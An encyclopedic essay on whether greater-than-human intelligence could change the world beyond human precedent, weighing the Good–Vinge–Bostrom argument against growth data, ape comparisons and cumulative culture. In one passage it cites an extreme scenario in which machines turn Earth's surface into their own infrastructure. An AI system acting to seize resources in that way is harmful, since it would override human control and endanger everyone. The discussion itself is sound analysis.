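# Whether greater-than-human intelligence could transform the world beyond human precedent

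## The argument and its terms

Greater-than-human intelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, that outperforms the best humans and human groups across most kinds of thinking. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, physicists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that such intelligence could transform the world beyond human precedent, meaning it could cause changes larger or faster than any that humans have caused. One such change would be the world economy doubling in a year or two instead of in decades. Sceptics reply that progress needs more than thought, because experiments take time, materials run short, and other people have to agree.

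Most of this literature is about computers, but the idea does not depend on them. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become superhuman minds, large computer networks that become superhuman minds together with their users, links between person and computer so close that the pair counts as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the human intellect. What such a mind could do is a separate question from when it might arrive and whether it would be safe.

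### The premises

Reduced to its parts, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human minds caused the largest recent changes on Earth.
2. They did so mainly through abilities that come in degrees, such as reasoning, planning and learning from one another.
3. Minds with much more of those abilities are possible.
4. The world still holds large changes that such minds could bring about.

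So such minds could cause change beyond human precedent.

The historical record bears on premise 1, because population, land use and economic output leave traces that researchers can measure. The word "recent" limits the claim, since over billions of years microbes and asteroids have changed the planet at least as much as people have.

Premise 2 is harder to establish, because people have hands, language and inherited knowledge as well as brains. *Why AI Safety?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives most weight to reasoning, planning and science. It argues that humans did not evolve separate mental modules for theoretical physics, software and heart surgery, so a fairly small set of differences from chimpanzees must support all of them. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) also traces a great leap in ability to minor changes in brain size and organisation,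 but he includes the power to accumulate information over generations among the results. If humans succeed mainly through cumulative culture, in which people copy and improve on one another's knowledge and skills, then one brilliant mind might achieve rather little on its own, while a large society of quick learners might achieve a great deal. Comparisons between species, and between more and less able people, help to distinguish the effects of individual intelligence from those of cumulative culture.

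Intelligence can "come in degrees" without having a single scale. One person may play better chess and another write better music, yet either person far outperforms a chimpanzee at both activities. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI (2025) answer no, and accept that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus.

The evidence for premise 3, that greater minds are possible, comes from physics and biology. The present limit on intelligence may be accidental. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the need for a wider birth canal, which would have hindered walking on two legs, held back the evolution of larger brains. An engineer can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. More computing power does not guarantee more ability, but the pelvis limits only humans. Machines that already beat people at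 particular tasks provide a more direct test.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which claims both that physical law still permits large changes and that a shortage of thought prevents them, or at least that more thought would find a way round whatever does. "Returns to intelligence" means how much more a mind achieves in the world for each increase in its ability to think. These returns could be high in chemistry and low in weather forecasting. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains why returns are low in some systems. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until detailed forecasts fail, so a better mind gains little in predicting the details, although it can still learn the averages. Growth models and calculations of materials, energy and heat test premise 4 most directly. The absence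 of greater minds on Earth and of visible civilisations in the sky is also relevant, because one might expect some trace of such minds if they were both possible and very effective.

A loose definition of intelligence can make the whole argument true merely by the choice of words. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece on the site of IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, complained that David Chalmers had given a talk on the subject without defining AI or the two higher levels in his argument, AI+ and AI++. The usual remedy is to define intelligence by performance. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point out that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, define intelligence by capabilities, without specifying the inner workings that produce them. But those capabilities are "predicting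 and steering the world", and a machine that by definition steers the world well will of course change it. The argument has content only if greater intelligence means better thinking, which leaves the size of its effect on the world to be settled by evidence.

### How the argument developed

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* traces this loop through software, chip technology and chip production. Self-improvement of this kind is one route to greater-than-human minds, but none of the four premises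 depends on it. Good said little about how the machine would change the world, beyond that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Vinge doubted that anyone could foresee much of what would follow, but he gave a reason to expect a large change, one he considered comparable to "the rise of human life on Earth". Natural selection tests solutions in the world itself, which Vinge described as acting as its own simulator. Animals vary, the ill-suited ones die, and a solution emerges over many generations. People can run the trials in their heads instead. They can imagine a bridge, see that it would fall and imagine another, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge concluded that a mind that ran such simulations at much higher speed would depart from the human past as radically as humans departed from the lower animals.

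The comparison has force because humans did escape a pace that had limited every earlier species. But human foresight replaced real trials with imagined ones, whereas Vinge's faster mind would run more imagined trials in the same time. Imagined trials are only as good as the model of the world they rely on, and people correct that model through observation and experiment, which take as long as the physical events they involve. A mind that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them, but that advantage would come from thinking better rather than faster.

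In *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". The rate-limiting step in a process is the slowest one, and speeding up the others barely helps. He supports the claim by pointing out that every invention, idea and theory has passed through a human intellect. This shows that thought is necessary but not that it is the slowest step, since every invention also needed food, materials and somebody willing to try it. Better minds would speed up nearly everything if Bostrom is right, but they would spend much of their time waiting if some other step is slower. He expected superintelligence to quickly develop many theoretically possible technologies, including advanced molecular manufacturing, the copying of human brains into software, and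 self-replicating probes that colonise space. His 2014 book notes that world growth has jumped to a faster pace before and that some people expect another jump, but Bostrom places little weight on the pattern and holds that the case "need not rely on curve-fitting".

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) brought the argument to readers of The Independent in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The three physicists and one computer scientist wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, and they put the end of war, disease and poverty high on the list of what a magnified intelligence might achieve. They also wrote that there are no fundamental limits to what can be achieved, because no physical law stops matter from computing better than a human brain does. That premise is sound and supports the claim that greater minds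 are possible, but the conclusion is much too broad, because even a far better computer would be bound by the speed of light and the laws of thermodynamics.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the Spanish conquistadors as an example in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that human groups have repeatedly turned modest leads in science, technology and planning into dominance over other groups whose brains had the same size and design. A machine that thought thousands of times faster, never slept and could copy itself would start with a far larger lead. But if the brains were alike, the conquistadors owed their lead to what their society had accumulated, so the example equally supports the view that human success comes from culture.

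### Speed, number and quality

A mind can exceed the human mind by being faster, by combining many minds, or by thinking better. Bostrom's book treats these as three forms of superintelligence, and *Superintelligence 5*, the notes of a 2014 reading group on the book, explains how they differ.

A fast mind does what a human mind does, but in less time. At a thousand times human speed, it would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. The outside world would seem slow to it, and waiting twelve hours for a bacterial culture to grow would be like waiting 500 days. Writers tend to start with speed because electronic components already switch far faster than neurons fire.

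Intelligence can increase through number, when many minds work at once. Companies, governments and academic fields are already collective intelligences, and they become more capable when they add members or organise them better. Software would make adding members easier. Bostrom notes that each copy of a machine mind could start life with all the knowledge of its predecessors, whereas a human child has to go to school. However, the work must divide into parts that can be done in parallel, and the minds doing them must communicate. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little faster than one. Groups partly make up for this with their varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could also try different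 approaches in turn.

Quality is the hardest to define. A mind of higher quality can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, just as humans do work that no other animal can. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight, and plainly thought it would not. He called greater speed alone "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for a difference in quality.

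Bostrom holds that speed, number and quality have the same indirect reach, because a mind with any one of these advantages could eventually develop the others. But no number of dogs, at any speed, will design a better mind. Both claims can be true if speed and number can make up for quality only above some threshold of ability, and if humans, who do science, are already above it. Nobody knows whether there is another threshold higher up. If some ideas are as far beyond people as algebra is beyond dogs, ten million fast human-like minds could reach them only by first building a different kind of mind.

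### Possible, likely and fast

The word "singularity" has covered so many claims that Bostrom stopped using it. In a 2007 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky sorted the discussion into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, requires any version of the hypothesis to specify a quantity and to claim that its growth will accelerate and that the acceleration will produce a discontinuity in human history. Much of the confusion goes away if one asks separately whether transformative change is possible, whether it is likely, and whether it would be fast.

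The weakest of these claims is that such a transformation is possible. It requires only that physics permits a greater-than-human mind and that this mind could eventually bring about one unprecedented change. The claim that a transformation is likely requires more, even assuming such minds exist. They, or the people directing them, would have to want large changes, and no law, rival or shortage could prevent those changes. Societies do leave abilities unused. For example, airlines flew passengers across the Atlantic faster than sound from the 1970s until 2003, then stopped even though people still knew how to do it.

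Whether greater intelligence could transform the world is a separate question from how quickly it would do so. The writer Kevin Kelly, whose view *Superintelligence 6* reports in the same reading group's notes, thinks that faster thought would not speed up progress all that much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Even if he is right, greater minds might still remake the world over several centuries, so his objection counts only against rapid change. Conversely, the fact that physics permits some astonishing machine does not mean that somebody would have it running within weeks. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, separates the two questions for AI itself, asking first how much more capable than humans it could become and then how easily it could acquire that capability.

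### Yardsticks

Economic output is the most common measure of transformation. Growth in world output above 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate, counts as explosive growth. At 30%, the economy doubles roughly every 2.6 years. An economy that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, while the same growth at 3% a year would take more than 230. Historical estimates of output go back far enough to allow comparison with the past. But output counts mainly what people pay for, so a discovery that makes something nearly free can have little effect on it.

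Knowledge has no natural unit, so a practical way to measure its growth is to ask how many years of discovery at the old rate would fit into one year at the new rate. The answer depends on which discoveries one counts. Discoveries can also come long before they are put to use. A mind might solve a century's worth of mathematical problems in a month without changing the price of food.

Control over matter and energy can be measured in tonnes and watts, so the same scale applies to a beaver dam, an industrial economy and a civilisation around another star. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* Yudkowsky and Soares describe an extreme case, in which machines convert the surface of the Earth into their own infrastructure and give off enough waste heat to boil the oceans. Some very important changes are small on this scale. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century,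 and people ended it with a modest quantity of vaccine and a great deal of organising.

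## How much humans have changed the world, and how fast

### The size of the change

Around 2020, the solid objects that people have made began to outweigh everything alive on Earth. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, estimate each at about 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry weight. Human-made mass includes buildings, roads, machines and other objects still in use, and most of it is concrete and gravel. In 1900 it was only 3% of living mass, but it has doubled about every 20 years since. People now add about 30 billion tonnes a year, so each week's additions weigh more than all the people on Earth.

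The team estimated the weight of the objects from yearly accounts of the materials that economies take in, build with and discard. For living things, which are about 90% plants by weight, they combined forest inventories, satellite surveys and 15 computer models of vegetation. The margin of error is about 6% for the objects and 16% for living matter, so the objects could have come to outweigh living things about six years earlier or later than estimated. The date also depends on what is counted. Including the water in living things, which is about half their weight, delays it to the 2030s, while including demolished buildings and other waste brings it forward to about 2013.

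Weight is a crude measure, since a tonne of gravel counts for as much as a tonne of microchips, but it gives a sense of how much people have made relative to their own size. People make up only about 0.01% of living mass, and the objects they keep in use weigh roughly ten thousand times as much as they do. People have also roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since farming began, mainly by clearing and managing forests.

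The shift is starkest among mammals. People and their livestock outweigh all wild mammals, including whales, by roughly twenty to one. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo made the best-known estimate in 2018 by multiplying the number of animals of each kind by a typical body weight. Later updates have changed the ratio only slightly. It remains approximate because most wild species are counted much less reliably than people and cattle.

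People now use energy at a rate of nearly 20 trillion watts, around thirty times the rate in 1800. That is more than 2,000 watts per person, compared with the roughly 100 watts a human body runs on. Modern figures come from records of fuel and electricity, but for 1800 historians have to estimate how much wood people burned.

### Three growth modes

Most of this growth took place in the last two centuries, after the world economy had begun to expand far faster than before. A growth mode is a long period in which the human economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three modes describe them well. He later gave rounder figures in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

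| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months (60 times faster) or three weeks (250 times faster). Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. The article in IEEE Spectrum gives a shorter range, a week to a month, which would follow from a starting doubling time of about six years. In the model that Hanson preferred in 2000, industry's own doubling time is 6.3 years, but the world has yet to reach it because the change from farming is still under way. World output took 19 years to double after 2000, so there is little sign of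 that faster pace so far.

Three growth modes give only two speed-ups, which is very little to base a forecast on. Hanson's dates for the next change ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on what he assumed the modes have in common. When he fitted his curves only to data up to 1900, one version gave 35-fold growth over the next century and his preferred version gave 22-fold. The economy actually grew 37-fold. But industry was already well established by 1900, so this tested only how well the curves extend an existing mode, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

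Hanson's account of how a new growth mode takes over is more useful than his dates. He suggests that a new mode starts as a small part of the economy, grows at its own faster rate, and shows up in world totals only once it is large. Farming populations seem to have grown this way for several thousand years before farming became the larger part of the world economy. Scientific journals have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when the whole economy still took about a century to double. Hanson takes this as weak evidence that new ways of creating and spreading knowledge drove the industrial mode. On his account, steady growth in the world total cannot rule out a much faster process that is still small.

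### Growth that feeds on itself

Other researchers see one long acceleration instead of Hanson's series of steps. They attribute it to larger populations having more ideas. Any number of farmers can use the same improved plough design, so a larger population gives everyone more inventions to use. Those inventions feed more people, who have more ideas. Michael Kremer built this loop into a model in 1993 and compared it with population estimates going back a million years. Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) applied a similar model to world output and added random shocks, such as epidemics.

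The core of these models is a short formula:

g = s × Yᴮ

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, Y is its size, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant percentage rate whatever its size. If B is 1, an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 200 years, so output would become infinite at a definite date. The same would happen for any B above zero, after a time of 1 ÷ (B × g), where g is the present growth rate.

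In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Open Philanthropy points out that they were evidently joking about the day. For world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which gave a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity. When he used population instead, the median moved to 2175.

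The formula stops describing a real economy as output approaches infinity. Output would have to double in a day and then in a second, yet crops take months to grow and factories must be built before they can produce anything. The formula assumes that new output turns into further growth at once, and it leaves out natural limits. When Roodman let economic activity wear down natural resources in a simulation, an economy that had been heading for infinity fell to zero instead. In his fitted model, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, mainly because the model omits so much. Growth could still be very fast before the omitted factors slow it.

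The curve has also overestimated growth well before the date when it reaches infinity. Leaving random shocks aside, reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Roodman found that growth has fallen short of the curve since 1960. One reason is that people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. The world average fell from about five births per woman in the early 1950s to two and a half in the late 2010s.

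### A century and a half at 2%

Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year through 150 years of automation, according to Chad Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises nearly twentyfold in 150. Americans adopted electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet during that time, but none of these produced a lasting change in the growth rate.

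One could conclude that great inventions do not raise the growth rate. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, because each new idea made up for the fading effect of older ones. Some economists also point to weak links, which are essential tasks that limit total output however fast everything else improves. Under any of these explanations, a technology can transform daily life while growth continues at its old pace.

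The growth modes and the accelerating curves describe total output, whereas the 2% record describes output per person. For most of history the two grew at very different rates, because nearly all growth in output came from population growth. Roodman's equation does badly when he fits it to income per person, which in a typical run becomes infinite by 6600 BC. Growth in total US output has even slowed, because population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% a year in the 2010s.

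Productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment, may not grow by even a steady percentage. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, so the percentage shrinks as the total grows. If productivity rises by 2 points a year, it grows by 2% when it stands at 100 and by 1% when it stands at 200. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Is Growth Additive?* and find that professional forecasts fit it too. Income can still grow by a steady percentage if people also acquire more equipment and schooling. Looking further back, Philippon finds that the yearly increase itself grew around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like a series of steps than a smooth curve.

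The record of 2% growth is strong evidence against expecting any one great invention to speed up growth, but much weaker evidence that nothing could. An economist in 1600 could have looked at thousands of years of very slow growth and predicted more of the same, and would have been wrong about the next few centuries.

### How good the ancient figures are

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so researchers multiply a rough population estimate by a guess at income per person. Roodman, for example, assumes that people in 10,000 BC lived on the equivalent of $400 a year. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Population figures for foragers before farming are even less reliable. Hanson relied on two estimates, one of them about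 half a million people, but Roodman noticed that the area and density given in the source of that estimate multiply to nearly 10 million.

Garfinkel concludes that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this continued an older trend. A single change from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well. He also doubts that one equation could describe foraging, farming and industrial economies. The number of foragers may have depended on human evolution and climate. Farming populations grew by clearing land and spreading crops and animals, and industrial societies added fossil fuels, mass schooling and organised research.

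Defenders of the accelerating curve have partial answers. In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mostly tests whether B equals 1, when any B above zero means accelerating growth. He accepts, though, that the acceleration may have come in episodes. In his paper, Roodman raised and lowered the ancient figures by as much as a factor of 2.7, and the median date only moved between 2043 and 2050. This test addresses the possibility that the figures are all too high or all too low, but not the possibility that the people who made the estimates already had a smooth curve in mind.

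Paul Christiano, a researcher who also replied to Garfinkel, used simple arithmetic to look for acceleration within the farming era. If the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would mean 13,000-fold growth, which is far too much, so growth must have been slower before the year 0. But if the estimate for the year 0 is too low and the economy only doubled by 1700, the same rate gives earlier growth of a hundredfold or less, which is quite possible. Christiano accepts that the evidence for acceleration among farmers is shaky. He still favours the continuous curve, partly because growth clearly kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are better, and partly because three separate modes need more adjustable numbers to fit the same history.

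The case for at least two accelerations in growth relies on hardly any ancient statistics. If the world economy had doubled every 15 years up to 2019, its output in about 1460 would have been just enough to keep one poor person alive. Growth before the industrial era must therefore have been far slower. Similarly, if about 4 million people were alive when farming began, and the population had doubled every 900 years until then, there would have been only one person some 20,000 years earlier. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so foragers must have multiplied much more slowly than farmers. Even if the estimate of 4 million is wrong by a factor of ten, the 20,000-year figure would change by only about 3,000 years.

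In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether advanced AI would cause explosive growth, but both accept that growth has accelerated sharply before. Holden Karnofsky argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that a further acceleration is plausible whether past growth followed a smooth curve or a series of separate modes. He adds that separate modes make the case somewhat weaker, because there is no strong reason to expect them to follow a regular pattern.

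### A record with only one kind of mind

The growth rate of the human economy rose about 15,000-fold between the foraging and industrial eras. Human brains have changed very little over the last ten thousand years, which include the beginning of farming and the rise of industry. So the pace of change can increase vastly without better brains, but history doesn't directly show what better brains would do. Clancy notes that people don't usually attribute the past accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence.

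The number of human minds has grown from a few million to more than eight billion. For most of history, growth sped up as the population rose, as Kremer's loop implies, although land, crops and energy supplies were increasing too. But the United States now spends far more on research than it did in the early twentieth century, and Clancy points out that growth has not sped up as a result. The extra research may have been needed just to keep growth from slowing.

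Besiroglu cites China, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong, which at times grew by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer economies. They could copy existing technologies and sell to rich foreign markets. Their example shows that people can build factories, roads and houses several times faster than the leading economies usually do, once they know what to build and can pay for it. This fits the idea that a shortage of new knowledge holds back the leading economies, but even these fast growers stayed well below the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth.

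Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* warns against assuming that intelligence would obviously be the cause of a future jump in growth. Thousands of processes reinforce themselves, he argues, but only a handful have ever changed the growth rate of the whole economy. For example, denser cities produce more inventions, some of which allow taller buildings and so denser cities, yet growth has not exploded. He suggests that the jump could instead come from making workers in factories. Factories can typically double a stock of equipment in a few weeks or months, but the equipment is of little use without people to run it, and people take decades to raise and train. If he is right, machines only as capable as ordinary workers would be enough to start a new growth mode, provided that factories could make them as quickly as other equipment.

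## How much of human success is due to intelligence

### The ape comparison

Human brains barely changed while people transformed the Earth, so records of growth provide little evidence of how much more a better brain could achieve. Comparisons between species, and between people of different ability, provide more direct evidence.

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived about six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Since then the human brain has grown to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, although the two brains have much the same overall anatomy. Perhaps a few hundred thousand chimpanzees remain in the wild, and their survival depends largely on what people do with their forests.

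Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, infers from this history that the returns to better minds did not fall off between ape and human. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with less energy, and further thinking were worth little, evolution would favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, such as in the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that extra thinking must have been worth the increasing energy it required.

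Yudkowsky adds an argument from population genetics. A mutation with a small reproductive advantage s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole species. Spreading takes about 2 × ln(N) ÷ s generations, where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. In a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,800 generations, or some 46,000 years. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance is 0.2% and the time is about 460,000 years. If each improvement to the brain had been worth much less than the one before, brain evolution would have slowed drastically. He reads the fossil record as instead showing steady or slightly accelerating growth in brain size.

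This argument's weak point is that evolution selects for reproductive success, which may have little to do with the power to change the world. A slightly cleverer person might have won more mates or outwitted more rivals without being much better at solving problems. Yudkowsky accepts that sexual selection could have inflated the reproductive benefit of intelligence in this way. Larger brains may also have been an advantage mainly because there was more and more to learn from other people, in which case culture produced part of that advantage.

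Brain growth also seems to have stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, and Yudkowsky allows that returns may have levelled off recently. His argument covers only the range from ape to human, and returns could fall just above it. He replies that there is no known reason for improvement to become much harder just above the human level. That is a fair reply to anyone who assumes a ceiling there, but it is not evidence that returns stay high beyond that level.

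### Learning from other people

The main objection to crediting intelligence for human success is that no human is very impressive alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has argued for two decades that people owe their success to cumulative culture. Many inherited skills are better than anything their users could have invented, and some work for reasons their users do not know.

One of Henrich's examples is bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide. People make it edible by soaking and toasting it at length. A clever cook might skip most of this work, because the food would taste fine and nobody would fall ill that week, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over years. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, people have to maintain some useful practices even when individual reasoning would lead them to stop. People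 of ordinary intelligence who invent and select ideas over many generations can produce far more sophisticated results than any single genius.

If this is right, young children should be better than apes at learning from others before they are better at much else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), which compared 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from reading and school. Each child or ape spent three to five hours on the same 16 tasks. Ten were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

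| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored twice as high on the social ones. The gap was widest in learning by watching, though that score comes from only three trials per participant. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans do not simply have more general intelligence than apes, because that would have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. They acknowledged that the human speciality might instead be understanding unseen causes of every kind, including other people's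 thoughts, since the children also did better at working out hidden physical causes.

Two features of the test make the equal physical scores less striking. Subjects could succeed by guessing on most of the physical tasks but on few of the social ones, which pushes the physical scores closer together. The apes were also much older than the children, who had most of their mental growth ahead of them. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee at reasoning about objects will soon far surpass it. The experiment shows which human advantage appears first, but not how much of the adult advantage comes from culture and how much from further brain development.

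Social skills are not enough either, and neither is a human upbringing without a human brain. The same researchers note that dogs beat chimpanzees on social tasks, yet dogs have developed no technology. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee named Viki in their home almost like a daughter, and she learned to say only about four words. This was partly because of her vocal tract, but chimpanzees that later learned signs never acquired much grammar either.

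Culture seems to need a certain level of individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* describes a middle range of ability in which copying is useful, because below it nobody knows enough to be worth copying and above it learners can find things out for themselves. If human success is a product of brains and culture together, neither accounts for a fixed share of it. For greater-than-human intelligence, what matters is how much more would be achieved with better brains and the same culture, and no comparison with apes measures that.

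### Lost tools and stranded explorers

If skills reside in groups, a group that becomes too small should lose some of them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the islanders' toolkit had about 24 items, while mainlanders had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and fish-hooks. Bone tools had grown rarer over thousands of years and vanished from the island's archaeological record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared around the same time, although some archaeologists suspect the earlier ones came from the stomachs of butchered seals.

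Henrich explained the loss with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them:

change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.58 + ln N)

Whether a group's average skill improves depends on how many people learn from one another, how far a typical copy falls short of the expert, and how widely the copies vary. For a skill where the typical shortfall is eight times the variation, the average improves only if more than about 1,700 people learn from one another. For a harder skill, where the shortfall is nine times the variation, it takes more than about 4,550. An island of 3,000 people would therefore keep improving at the easier skill while slowly losing the harder one.

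Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the historical account. They point out that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size has no such effect when people learn only from their parents. They also argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end to a point, which is easier than making the bark canoes and woven baskets that Tasmanians continued to produce. Of eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex culture, only two found that size mattered.

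Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model requires only a little copying of the most skilled people in addition to learning from parents. They also objected that a census is a poor measure of how many people learn from one another, because a small band may learn from many neighbours. They left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and argued that little depends on this one case.

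Other tests of whether larger populations develop more complex culture have had mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that, among 40 farming and herding populations, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. But *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reported an experiment in which people making paper planes improved over successive rounds when they could study one earlier design, but not when they could study two or four. The extra designs may have overloaded their memory. The evidence from Tasmania is too disputed to support much. The disagreement is mostly about whether the number of people drives culture, and both sides accept that people depend on what others have taught them.

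Stranded explorers are better evidence of that dependence. Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic in 1845 with two well-equipped ships, and all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. John Ross had brought most of his crew through four winters there a few years earlier. *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) considers the part the Inuit played in the different outcomes.

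The explorers Burke and Wills died in 1861 beside an Australian creek where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The two men had been eating nardoo, a local fern, probably without preparing it in the way that makes it safe. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

These men had normal brains and every reason to think hard, yet they could not work out in months what their neighbours had learned from earlier generations. The comparison isn't perfect, since Franklin's crews were sick and 129 men may have been more than the local hunting could feed. Outsiders could also learn these techniques. *The Changing Landscape of Arctic Traditional Food* (Lougheed, 2010) recounts that Roald Amundsen spent two years in the Arctic and credited his success in reaching the South Pole in 1911 to what the Inuit had taught him. A good student can learn in a couple of years what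 took centuries to develop. We can't infer from these expeditions how quickly a much better mind could learn such techniques, or reinvent them without a teacher.

### Chollet and the power of tools

François Chollet, the software engineer who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, applied the cultural argument to machines in an essay of 2017. He wrote that human brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", one that includes books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges, so the gift went largely unused. By the same reasoning, Chollet expected that a superhuman brain placed in a human body today would achieve little more than a smart contemporary does. He thought that the environment, rather than the brain, now limits what people can do. (His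 later claim that intelligence itself has an upper bound is a different argument.)

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of technology. The distinction is useful because a person with a calculator can outperform a much better mathematician without one, although someone had to invent the calculator first.

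Yudkowsky responded in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that Chollet's argument would also rule out humans. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and even the cleverest do not build rockets, but it would be wrong to conclude that no primate could reach the Moon. He guessed that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. If the environment were the only limit, progress would not speed up at all.

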